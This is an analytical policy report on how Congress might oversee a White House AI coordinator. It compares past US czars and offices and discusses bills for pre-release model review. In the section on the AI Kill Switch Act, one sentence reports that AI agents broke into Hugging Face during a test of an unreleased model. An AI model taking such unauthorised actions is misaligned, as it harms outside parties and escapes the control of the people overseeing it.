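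The patient may wait a long time even for Commerce's records. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to answer within 20 working days, but disputes over what they can withhold often last for years. The Act's exemptions don't limit what Congress can demand, so the committee chair could see documents that the patient can't.

The hospital company's best option might be to sue the developer. Its lawyers could then demand the developer's emails, including any warnings sent to the White House. Those emails would show what the developer told officials, but not what the officials did about it.

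### Can voters do the job instead?

There is a good argument for shielding advisers from outside scrutiny. An adviser who thinks a popular model is dangerous may need to say so before the evidence is complete, and may keep quiet if the memo could end up in a newspaper. The Supreme Court made a similar point about candid advice in its 1974 case on the Nixon tapes. On this view, the president makes the decisions and voters can punish him for bad ones, so Congress does not need to question his staff.

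Agencies, like the White House, keep much of their internal discussion confidential, but their heads still have to explain what they decided. Elections are a crude way to judge AI policy because voters choose between parties on all issues at once. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026 after a campaign mostly about the cost of living. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants stronger AI rules, put AI "maybe" fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. Trump can't run for president again. If an adviser hides a warning, voters may hear about it only after something has gone wrong.

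### What could a Democratic Congress compel?

When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will have at least 258 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?*. They will run the committees and decide whom to subpoena.

Congressional committees can get the most from AI companies, which cannot claim executive privilege. A statute also lets the Senate sue a company that refuses to comply with a subpoena. Wiblin suggested asking developers under oath whether they had run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. House Democrats have already asked five companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. From January their committees could subpoena the records of a particular incident, but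 they would need a law to impose a permanent reporting duty on every developer.

Agency officials also have to respond. A committee could call Lutnick to explain the June order to Anthropic and demand the risk assessment behind it, and members could read any classified parts in private. It would have more trouble with Wiles, because the Justice Department considers advisers like a chief of staff immune. If a lawsuit against her took as long as the one against McGahn, Trump's term would be over or nearly over by the time it ended.

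The Force's report to Trump, due in February, will be an early test of accountability because he has not promised to publish it. Clayton could discuss AI threats at a hearing, and the White House could still withhold the report as confidential advice.

Passing new laws will be harder. Democrats need four more votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members, as Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) notes, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 32 House Republicans. Trump has already promised to send bills back "with a nice stamp veto", according to the Los Angeles Times article *'Lawyer up'* (2026).

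Congress has a better chance with a spending bill, because a president who vetoes one may shut down part of the government. It could attach a condition that stops money for the Force unless the Force shares its findings. Trump might sign the bill and then object to the condition, as Obama did. The Senate could also hold up Trump's nominees for other jobs until the White House produced a witness, though it can't hold up a czar who needs no confirmation.

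The committees will have to weigh AI against other demands on their time. Robert Garcia, who is in line to chair the House Oversight Committee, has sent 12 notices telling people to preserve documents. The subjects Outlook India lists include the Trump family's possible conflicts of interest and alleged misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security. Democratic leaders have said their first priority is making life more affordable.

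## What became of earlier White House coordinators?

If Congress wants more than testimony from the Super Intelligence Force, it could replace the force with a permanent body, as it has done with earlier White House coordinators. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it replaced one coordinator with a department. For drugs, cybersecurity and pandemics, it created permanent coordinating offices, which had a firmer legal basis than a czar but no power over private companies. Coordinators seem to have done best on short tasks that agencies already had the legal power to carry out.

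### Homeland security: from adviser to department in 13 months

President George W. Bush created the Office of Homeland Security by executive order on 8 October 2001 and put Tom Ridge, until then governor of Pennsylvania, in charge. The order told Ridge to write a national strategy against terrorism and coordinate the agencies carrying it out. He could also tell the budget office how much money he thought those agencies needed. But he couldn't give orders to the Coast Guard, the Customs Service or the Border Patrol, which belonged to three different departments.

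Ridge's office introduced a colour-coded scale of threat warnings in March 2002 and published its strategy that July. In late 2001 Ridge had also proposed a larger change, merging the border agencies. The departments that would have lost them objected, and the merger stalled because Bush was not yet ready to overrule his Cabinet.

Congress moved faster where it wanted someone to have binding power. In November 2001, six weeks after Ridge started, it created the Transportation Security Administration to screen air passengers and set security rules for airlines.

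In spring 2002 senior senators from both parties asked Ridge to testify about spending on homeland security. He refused to appear formally because he was a presidential adviser, and offered private briefings instead. His refusal gave members of Congress another argument for a department with a confirmed head. Bush had opposed creating a department but changed his mind in June, and the White House then let Ridge testify in favour of it. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002. The Act combined 22 agencies with about 170,000 employees into the new department, and Ridge became its first secretary.

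The department did not take in the CIA or the FBI, so sharing intelligence about terrorists had to be handled separately. Bush set up the National Counterterrorism Center by executive order in August 2004, about a month after the 9/11 Commission recommended it, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*. Congress put the center into law soon afterwards. The center analyses intelligence and plans operations for other agencies, but it never took on the full operational role the commission wanted.

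### Drugs: a coordinator with a say over budgets

Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1988. Its director, the "drug czar", needs Senate confirmation and has a power that no White House AI adviser has had, called budget certification. GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) explains how it worked in the 1990s:

1. By 1 July each year, the drug office told departments which programmes it wanted them to fund.
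2. Departments sent the office their drug budgets before sending them to the White House budget office, OMB.
3. The director certified in writing whether each budget was adequate for the national drug strategy.
4. If it wasn't, the director had to name the programme or sum that would make it adequate. The law said that the department "shall comply" before going to OMB.

The director could only tell a department that it was asking for too little. Certification was also a matter of opinion, since the office's own memoranda said it was not meant to be a technical analysis.

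In 1997 the director, retired general Barry McCaffrey, used this power against the Pentagon. Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997) called his criticism of another agency's drug effort unprecedented for the office. The figures below are for the Pentagon's drug programmes.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Enacted for fiscal year 1998 | $848 million |
| Pentagon's first request for 1999 | $809 million |
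| Amount McCaffrey wanted | $950 million |
| President's proposal to Congress | $883 million |
| Enacted for 1999, including emergency money | $937 million |

McCaffrey wanted $141 million more than the Pentagon had requested: $75 million to reduce coca growing in the Andes, $24 million for work with Mexico, $12 million for the Caribbean and $30 million for the National Guard. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon’s Effort in Fight* reported his claim that federal law let him direct the Pentagon's drug spending. An official in his office said he was doing this to make a point.

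On 6 November he told Defense Secretary William Cohen that he could not certify the budget. Cohen did not comply, replying the same day that the sums were excessive and that the Pentagon could not spend more in the Andes until Congress gave it the authority. The drug office was also in an awkward legal position, because the law that authorised it had expired on 30 September and Congress was keeping the office open through a spending act.

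McCaffrey then asked OMB for the full $141 million. In December the Pentagon agreed to add money, and the president's proposal ended up $74 million above the Pentagon's first request, a little over half the increase McCaffrey wanted. The Pentagon also promised to move $15 million in expected savings to the National Guard. Congress later added another $54 million, which left the total increase $13 million short of McCaffrey's figure.

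Some of this apparent success might have happened anyway. The Pentagon usually finished its budget in late December, and had told McCaffrey in September that it might add drug money by then. Congress also raised the drug budgets of all four agencies that GAO studied in detail, including two whose budgets McCaffrey had certified without dispute. Members wanted to spend more on stopping drugs at the border and abroad. They passed a law to encourage that spending, though McCaffrey opposed it as micromanagement.

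Certification let the drug office change what the health department requested, but OMB had more influence over what the president proposed. In October 1997 the drug office drafted a letter refusing to certify the budget of the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, because the budget did too little to expand drug treatment. In response, the health department raised the agency's request by about $192 million, to $1.63 billion, and the drug office certified it. But OMB did not accept the whole increase, and the president proposed $1.36 billion, less than the agency had asked for before the dispute.

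McCaffrey had stronger formal powers. He could block an agency from moving more than $5 million between drug programmes, but his officials could not remember the office ever doing so. He could shift money between agencies only if both agreed, and never tried. He could also issue notices directing how agencies spent their drug money, but had issued none by 1999. His officials told GAO that they preferred to negotiate, partly to protect their relationships with the agencies. They also thought that the power to issue spending notices made agencies more willing to listen, even if it was not used.

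The statute has kept the office in existence, but it is much harder to tell whether the office has reduced the harm from drugs. Annual overdose deaths passed 100,000 in 2021, more than three decades after Congress created the office. A coordinator can't be blamed for the arrival of fentanyl, but the budget process did not prevent the overdose crisis.

### Cybersecurity: a post that one adviser could abolish

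President Obama announced in May 2009 that he would appoint a White House cybersecurity coordinator, but he didn't name one, Howard Schmidt, until December. The job was part of the National Security Council staff, and no statute required it. The coordinators helped develop policies, such as how the government should respond to a major attack. In 2017 Rob Joyce, the last of them, published the rules for deciding when the government should tell software makers about flaws it has found.

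Earlier White House coordinators couldn't make an agency fix its own computers. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Its inspector general had recommended the year before that it consider shutting down systems that lacked valid security approval. In December 2014 Congress gave the power to issue binding security directives to civilian agencies to the Department of Homeland Security rather than a White House coordinator.

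In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's new national security adviser, abolished the cybersecurity coordinator's post. According to CyberScoop, he called it redundant because other officials already covered the work. Federal News Network's *GAO examining whether Trump administration erred by axing cybersecurity coordinator* reported that Gene Dodaro, the head of GAO, told a House committee he was surprised.

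GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) looked at what happened next. The administration published a national cyber strategy in September 2018 and finished an unpublished plan for carrying it out the following June. The auditors could read the plan but could not keep a copy, so they transcribed parts of it. It contained 191 activities:

- 46 had no goals or timelines.
- 160 had no information about the resources they needed. The plan excused agencies from providing any if they thought they could do the work within their existing budgets.
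- 88 were important enough for the council's staff to oversee directly or take a "significant interest" in, but the staff could not define that phrase.

Agencies judged their own progress and could leave an ongoing activity out of their reports if it had no specific goals.

The council's staff told GAO that the senior director for cyber had taken over the coordinator's duties, but did not describe those duties. GAO concluded that it was unclear who was responsible for holding agencies to the plan. GAO did not compare the plan with one from the coordinator's time, so its findings do not show that he had done better. Many of the plan's gaps came from how the staff wrote it, and a coordinator could have written an equally vague one.

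GAO suggested that Congress create a White House leadership post with enough authority, for example over budgets, to get the work done. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber defence, had already recommended a Senate-confirmed director. Commission members told Congress that four administrations had struggled to coordinate cyber policy, according to testimony published by House Oversight Committee Democrats.

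Congress created the National Cyber Director in January 2021, in the same defence law that established the National AI Initiative Office. The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* places the office in the Executive Office of the President. The Senate must confirm the director, and the president can dismiss them at any time. The first director, Chris Inglis, took office that July, more than three years after Bolton abolished the earlier post.

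The director has a stronger position than the old coordinator but not much more power. According to Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, the director can hire staff, review agencies' cyber budgets and recommend changes, but can't force agencies to make them. The director can also write plans for responding to attacks, but needs the president's approval and can't make anyone follow them. The director's budget power is weaker than the drug czar's, although GAO had pointed to control over budgets as an example of what the new leader might need.

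Inglis partly made up for this by appointing a deputy who also worked at OMB as the government's chief information security officer, so the office had someone inside the body that agencies listen to on spending. GAO reported that the office had about 55 employees by August 2022 and expected to reach 75. The National AI Initiative Office has never had nearly that many. In 2023 the cyber director's office published a new strategy and a plan that gave each task a responsible agency and a deadline, a clear improvement on the plan GAO had criticised.

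The statute has not kept the director's job filled. After Inglis left in February 2023, the office had only an acting head for ten months. His successor, Harry Coker, left on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and Sean Cairncross did not start until 2 August, according to *United States National Cyber Director*. The statute also has not settled who leads on cyber policy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has urged the government to clarify how the director's responsibilities differ from those of other senior cyber officials, and Cairncross's disagreements with the Treasury in 2026 suggest that clarification was needed.

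### Ebola: four months and a lot of help

Obama named Ron Klain as Ebola response coordinator on 17 October 2014. A man who had caught Ebola in Liberia had died in a Dallas hospital nine days earlier, and two of his nurses were ill. Klain was a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents. Critics objected that he had no medical background, but the government had plenty of doctors and needed someone who could get large agencies to work together.

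Those agencies already had most of the powers they needed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could quarantine travellers, the Department of Homeland Security could decide which airports travellers used, and the military could build treatment centres in West Africa. Congress added about $5.4 billion in emergency money that December. Klain could therefore concentrate on getting agencies to use the powers and money they had, instead of looking for a law that might apply.

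By early December, 35 American hospitals were ready to treat Ebola patients. The two nurses recovered, and nobody else caught the disease inside the United States. Klain left in February 2015, when the epidemic in West Africa had slowed but not ended.

Klain can't take all the credit for containing Ebola. Obama had announced the military mission a month before appointing him, and the day before Klain started work, the government ordered travellers from the affected countries to enter through one of five airports. Ebola also spreads mainly through direct contact with body fluids, which makes it much easier to contain in a rich country than a disease like flu. Klain had no authority over the states. Two days after he started, the governors of New York and New Jersey ordered quarantines for some returning health workers, which went further than federal policy.

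### Pandemics: an office that Congress requires and presidents can empty

After the Ebola outbreak, the Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefense on the National Security Council staff. In May 2018, the same month that Bolton abolished the cybersecurity coordinator's post, he broke up the directorate and moved its staff to other teams. Tim Morrison, who ran one of those teams, later argued that combining the work had made it stronger.

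Covid-19 arrived less than two years later. The loss of the directorate may have contributed less to the slow American response than critics often suggest. One of the worst early failures was the faulty test kits that the CDC sent out in February 2020, a technical problem that a coordinator could not have fixed. But a forceful coordinator might have noticed sooner that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was holding back tests from other laboratories, and pressed it to allow them.

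President Biden created the post of Covid-19 response coordinator by executive order on his first day in office. In December 2022, Congress established the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. In a later order, reproduced on CustomsMobile, Biden moved the coordinator's functions to the new office and ended the post.

The office's primary function under the U.S. Code is to advise the president on biological threats and how to prepare for them. The president appoints the director without Senate confirmation, although the 2022 law that created the office also introduced that requirement for the head of the CDC. The director can hire at most 25 employees.

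NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy peaked at 15 people in 2024, while a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that it had more than 20. The higher figure may include people on loan. Under its first director, Paul Friedrichs, the office coordinated the response to bird flu and a severe form of mpox. It also mapped government spending on vaccines, tests and treatments to find gaps, and wrote a playbook for future outbreaks.

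Most of the staff left around Trump's inauguration. Think Global Health counted six who stayed, and all six had left by the end of June 2025. Trump had not appointed a director, even though the law requires the office to exist.

Accounts differ on who led the office. NOTUS described Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert who resigned in July 2025, as its head. The office's former leader wrote that Parker had never held that job and had instead run the National Security Council's biosecurity team. Her account is more detailed and she knew the office well, though she had reason to be upset about its fate. In both accounts, the office was empty by mid-2025.

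The office stayed empty for about a year. In July 2026, during a very large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration brought in Sara Brenner from the health department to lead the office as its only official. The White House also appointed a specialist, Rachel Idowu, to the National Security Council, and told NOTUS that the council and two other White House bodies were handling pandemic preparedness together. Former officials respected Idowu's experience but doubted that two people could do the work.

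CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reported that the administration made Brenner acting head of the FDA on 30 November. Neither that article nor CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* mentioned whether she would keep the pandemic job. If she does, she will probably have little time for it.

The turnover may have delayed new rules for research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Trump ordered the rules in 2025 and gave OSTP deadlines of up to 180 days, but they were still unfinished more than a year later. A former official told NOTUS that the White House staff who work on these issues "keep turning over". The pandemic office, which had played an important part in finishing such policies under Biden, had no staff to help.

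### When do czars succeed?

Vaughn and Villalobos (2012), in *The Policy Czar Debate*, called the results of Obama's use of czars "a mixed bag", with as many successes as failures. They thought that czars let a president show that an issue mattered, but that the political and organisational drawbacks had come to outweigh the benefits. By then, opposition had grown so strong that the two scholars no longer considered high-profile czars practical.

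That conclusion is partly about publicity. A coordinator who attracts less attention might avoid the backlash, and Klain's appointment two years later suggests that a crisis can make a prominent czar acceptable again. Vaughn and Villalobos's later book, *Czars in the White House* (2015), describes czars as a way for presidents to deal with political polarisation and a complicated government, which helps explain why presidents keep appointing them even when the results are uneven.

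The cases above suggest some more specific conditions. The table compares them.

| Coordinator | Legal basis | Staff or money | Main result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Homeland Security, 2001 | Executive order | White House staff, some on loan | National strategy and threat warnings, but no merger of the border agencies | Congress created a department in 2002 |
| Drug control office, 1988 | Statute | Reviewed a drug budget of about $17.9 billion in 1999 | Some influence on what agencies requested | Still exists |
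| Cybersecurity coordinator, 2009 | President's decision | Part of the National Security Council staff | Joint policies and attack plans | Bolton abolished the post in 2018 |
| National Cyber Director, 2021 | Statute | About 55 people in 2022 | Public strategy with named agencies and deadlines | Still exists, with long gaps between directors |
| Ebola coordinator, 2014 | President's decision | Agencies got about $5.4 billion | Hospitals prepared; no wider spread in the United States | Ended after four months |
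| Pandemic office, 2022 | Statute | At most 25 employees | Outbreak coordination and a playbook | Empty for about a year, then one official |

Klain had the easiest job in important respects, because agencies already had the necessary powers, Congress provided the money, and everyone could tell when the task was done. Ridge had just as much public attention, but he needed departments to give up some of their agencies. The cyber coordinators dealt with a permanent risk, so their post needed to continue under successive national security advisers, but it was eventually eliminated.

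Frontier AI is more like the harder cases, because the risk will last and no agency has the equivalent of the CDC's quarantine powers for a dangerous model.

Congress often replaces a temporary coordinator with something permanent, but among these cases only homeland security ended with a department that could bind people outside government. For cybersecurity and pandemics, Congress wrote a coordinator into law and left the legal powers with the agencies that already had them. The pandemic office was left with no staff despite the 2022 statute.

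### Did the homeland security department do better?

The Department of Homeland Security partly solved the problem of Ridge's lack of power. Its secretary could give orders to the agencies that had resisted Ridge, and had to answer to Congress for what they did. But GAO put the department's creation on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2003 because merging so many agencies was so difficult. A year later, the 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders were answering to 88 congressional committees and subcommittees. That many committees can take up much of a secretary's time without any of them feeling responsible for the result.

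The Federal Emergency Management Agency was independent until it joined the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the agency's response was slow and disorganised. Critics argued that the merger had ended the agency's direct access to the president and put terrorism ahead of natural disasters. Weak leadership and failures by the city and the state probably contributed too.

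The Transportation Security Administration had a narrower job and clear legal powers, but it also failed badly at times. In 2015, news reports revealed that undercover testers had smuggled fake weapons or explosives past its screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

The Department of Homeland Security shows that a statute and legal powers don't guarantee good work. But some of its problems came from the size of the merger that created it, which a small new agency would not face. Its officials also had to answer for their failures. After Katrina, the head of FEMA resigned and the secretary testified to Congress. In 2015, the acting head of the TSA lost his job within hours of reports that airport screeners had failed security tests.

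### Are these cases a fair sample?

The four cases here are probably not typical of White House coordinators. Three ended with a new statute or department after a disaster or years of frustration, and the fourth, the drug office, began as a statute, so the list makes it look as if Congress usually steps in. The White House AIDS office is a counterexample. President Clinton created it in 1993, and Congress has never made it a statutory office, although HIV remained a serious problem. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* listed its director's post as vacant in November 2026.

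Coordinators also tend to get little attention after they finish their work. In 1998 Clinton asked John Koskinen to prepare the government for the year 2000, when many computers might misread the date. Little went wrong, his council closed, and Congress had no reason to make it permanent. This fits the idea that coordinators do well on short tasks, but countries that had prepared much less also had few problems, so the danger may have been smaller than people feared.

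Presidents tend to appoint a czar when a problem already crosses several departments and is going badly, which would make czars look worse than they are. On short tasks the bias is in their favor, because some crises would have ended soon whoever was in charge.

A larger sample would help, and Law & Liberty's *All the President's Czars* suggests that researchers could use the lists of czars in Sollenberger and Rozell's book to study them as a group over time. Researchers would first have to agree on who counts as a czar. Vaughn has questioned whether scholars are right about what czars are, and the choice of definition could change the findings. For example, Sollenberger and Rozell's narrow definition would exclude the Senate-confirmed drug czar and probably Klain.

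## What is the best case for coordination without a new agency?

The mixed record of earlier White House coordinators doesn't prove that Congress should create an AI agency. A new agency would take time to set up and would still have to work with many other agencies. It might also end up serving the companies it regulated, or slow them down while Chinese developers caught up. Some of these arguments are strong, but they often support giving existing departments new powers more than relying on White House advisers.

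### Many agencies already deal with AI

Different federal agencies oversee drone deliveries, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, all of which now use AI. Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, gave these examples in September 2026 when he argued that "AI regulation should be use case and sector specific". He also thought it critical for someone at the White House to connect the agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump to Launch 'AI Force,' Name AI 'Czar'*. The White House's proposals to Congress that March covered so many subjects, from child safety to copyright, that Mondaq's *White House Releases Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) listed a dozen congressional committees and eight agencies and offices with a role.

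Congress often gives several agencies a share of the same job. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, by the law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012), explains why and argues that merging agencies or abolishing some of their functions will not solve the problems this creates. A review of the article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, notes that fifteen federal agencies play a role in food safety and twelve deal with exports. President Obama once joked that one department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and another in salt water.

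A frontier AI agency would have the same trouble. If it approved software that diagnoses cancer, it would need doctors like those at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If it left that work to the FDA, the two agencies would have to agree on where general-purpose models end and medical products begin. The health department would still have the most expertise in pathogens, and the National Security Agency (NSA) in hacking.

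Freeman and Rossi suggest ways to manage the overlap instead. Congress can require one agency to consult another before it acts, and agencies can sign formal agreements or write rules together. ACUS, a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work, based a set of proposals on their research.

Car standards show how well coordination can work without a new agency. In April 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Transportation Department issued joint limits on greenhouse gases and fuel use, which gave carmakers one consistent set of standards. Obama's climate czar, Carol Browner, had helped broker the deal with carmakers, and Freeman had worked on it at the White House.

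But Browner was coordinating two agencies that could already regulate carmakers. Many agencies have some authority over how people use AI, but none has clear authority over whether a developer may release a dangerous model, and coordination can't supply it. Defenders of coordination can reply that Congress should give that authority to an existing agency, which is easier than building a new one. That is a good reply, but it means that coordination alone isn't enough.

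Sharing a job also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for it. In *Congress's Agency Coordination*, Shah (2018) warned that laws requiring agencies to coordinate may "muddy lines of executive accountability" and give agencies more independence from the president. She would prefer the president to supervise such work, ideally starting before the agencies begin. A White House coordinator would therefore still be useful after Congress had decided which agency held the legal power.

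### Presidents can act before Congress does

Kagan, who worked in the Clinton White House before she wrote *Presidential Administration*, thought that a president could give agencies energy and direction when Congress was deadlocked. Clinton faced a hostile Congress for most of his presidency and pursued much of his domestic programme by telling agencies what he wanted them to do.

New agencies can be slow to start. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it did not open for a year and had no director until January 2012. Wiblin, who wants much stronger rules, thinks developers may be able to fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If he is right, an AI agency that took as long to find a director could miss some of the most important decisions. Existing departments can act quickly, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it restricted two Anthropic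 models three days after their launch.

However, a president's instruction can't make up for a missing law. In 1995 Clinton announced FDA rules to keep cigarettes away from young people. The Supreme Court struck them down in 2000, holding that Congress had not given the FDA power over tobacco. Congress granted that power in 2009. Clinton drew attention to the problem by acting before Congress did, but the FDA spent years in court and could not enforce most of the rules.

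Fast decisions can also leave companies unsure what to expect. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) reported in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI policy experts and civil society groups saw the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic as ad hoc and feared that such moves could undermine American leadership in AI. When the department lifted its controls, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

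The president can act while Congress is still writing a law, so the country doesn't have to choose between presidential action and legislation. Congress can also move quickly. It created the Transportation Security Administration ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the new agency had its own screeners in airports a year later. But it took a disaster to make Congress move that quickly, and people who worry about frontier AI want the government to act before one happens.

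### Would the companies capture a new regulator?

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. An AI agency would be easy to capture because it would deal with a handful of rich companies and hire many of its experts from them. Its staff might also hope to return to those companies at several times their government salary. If responsibility stays with several departments, a company has to win over more people.

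An agency could be captured by the industry it oversees, but so could advisers. David Sacks kept hundreds of technology investments while he was czar, and the chief executives of Nvidia and Meta sit on the outside council studying AI risks for the Super Intelligence Force. A captured adviser might at least leave with the president, while an agency could stay captured for decades. But an agency's rules and most of its decisions are public, so critics are more likely to notice the capture.

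Contact between officials and companies is also a poor measure of capture. Baxter (2012) accepted that the largest banks were close to their regulators, but thought that "something much more complicated than capture" was at work. AI officials need to talk to developers because developers know the models best. Rules about officials' investments and later jobs would probably do more good than keeping the two sides apart.

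Another worry is that Congress would write rules for last year's technology. The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily this can happen. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous systems shut down. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

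This is a good argument for letting an agency update the details, which White House advisers couldn't do.

### The race with China

The administration often presents regulation as a threat to America's lead in AI. When it unveiled its accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, a two-month review before each major release could erase much of American companies' lead.

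Many of the warnings about China are about state laws. Sacks told Fox News in *White House unveils its first national AI framework* that 50 different sets of rules could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". His objection supports having one national set of rules, which a federal regulator could write and enforce. A federal review would hurt competitiveness only if it took too long, cost too much or stopped the wrong models.

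Some rules might also protect America's lead over China. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models. If so, American companies are paying for research that their competitors get for free. He suggests a law that would make developers fix their security before they train more powerful models. That could slow American developers for a while, but it would also slow Chinese developers if they depend on the stolen work.

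Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants AI models reviewed before release and says the country can beat China while protecting itself. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he argued that Anthropic had cooperated with the government over its Mythos model, but that other developers might not. He is right that a voluntary system does the least to restrain developers who refuse to take part. However, an American law would have little power over a company that publishes its model's weights from Beijing. Gottheimer has a separate bill to keep Chinese models off government devices, but private users could still download them.

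### A confirmed director who reviews agency budgets

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes. Congress has several options short of a dedicated regulator like this, and the mildest is to make the White House coordinator permanent. Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill on 9 October 2026 to create an office for AI and emerging technology threats in the Executive Office of the President.

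MeriTalk's *Barrett Introduces Bill to Create Federal AI Oversight Office* describes a proposed office whose head would need Senate confirmation, sit in the Cabinet, advise the president, coordinate agencies and testify regularly before Congress. Five deputies would also need confirmation. That may be too many, since presidents have rarely filled all four of OSTP's similar posts.

Congress could also give the AI director the power to certify budgets, which the drug control office has but which is not among the powers MeriTalk lists. The director could then tell the Commerce Department that $27 million was too little for CAISI, its testing centre, and require the department to request more. The Office of Management and Budget could still cut the request before it reached Congress.

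Barrett modelled the office on that of the director of national intelligence, who has more power over budgets and puts together the main national intelligence budget instead of only commenting on other people's requests. Congress could give an AI director a similar say over money for testing models, though the departments that now control that money would object.

A director of this kind would be a named official with a permanent legal basis and a duty to answer questions. The office would also be better than a czar at getting money for technical work. But it could not stop a release or make a developer hand over its test results. In the water utility example, the director would call the chief executive with more authority than an adviser has, but the chief executive could still refuse.

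Barrett's bill also needs a new sponsor. William Lawrence, a Democrat who has called for a pause on AI development, won Barrett's House seat in November.

### A coordinator with a testing laboratory

A coordinator could also work with a body that already has engineers. That body would test models and explain the results, and the coordinator would take urgent findings to the president and get other departments to act. CAISI and the NSA are the obvious candidates, and each already has part of this role.

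In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is nearly four times what the administration requested for 2027, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI would evaluate models and write voluntary guidelines.

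The draft would also require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. These requirements would give a coordinator much better information than telephone calls do, and CAISI's engineers could help interpret it.

The draft drew opposition because it would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, opposed any attempt to stop states from protecting workers. Obernolte and Trahan developed part of the draft into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, but Trahan is now rewriting it and may go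 ahead without him.

The NSA has stronger cyber expertise and can work with classified information. Gottheimer and three colleagues from both parties had already proposed a more limited role for it in June 2025. Their bill, described in Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), would direct the agency to write a guide to protecting American AI from foreign adversaries. The NSA's disadvantage is secrecy, which would make it very hard for outsiders to check whether its tests were any good.

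With either body, the coordinator in the water utility example could send engineers as soon as the company agreed. The president would then have an independent test result, not just the company's account. If the company refused, the engineers could not run the test unless Congress had also made testing compulsory.

### The American AI Security Act

Congress could give existing agencies that power without setting up a new regulator. Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk describes a process that would work like this:

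1. The Commerce Department writes rules for covered models, in coordination with the Pentagon, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before releasing a covered model, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The developer must do this again after substantial changes.
3. The NSA has 30 days to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can take another 30 days if it needs them.
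4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it can release the model.
5. If the government doesn't finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway.

Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March. The NSA has until 31 March to review it, or 30 April with the extension. If its engineers find on 20 March that the model can break into water utilities, they can recommend safeguards, and the company generally can't release the model without those safeguards. If they have reached no conclusion by 30 April, the company can release it.

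The deadline makes the process more like merger control than drug approval. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials don't act in that time, the companies can normally complete the deal. A drug company must wait for the FDA's approval even if the FDA is late. Gottheimer's approach protects developers from indefinite delay, which is a sensible answer to worries about China. It also gives the NSA a strong reason to hurry.

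But the same rule could let a dangerous model through because the NSA had too few engineers or received five models in the same month. A president who disliked the reviews could weaken them by leaving the reviewers short of staff, without openly approving anything. It would be safer to let the NSA ask a court for more time when it had already found a serious problem.

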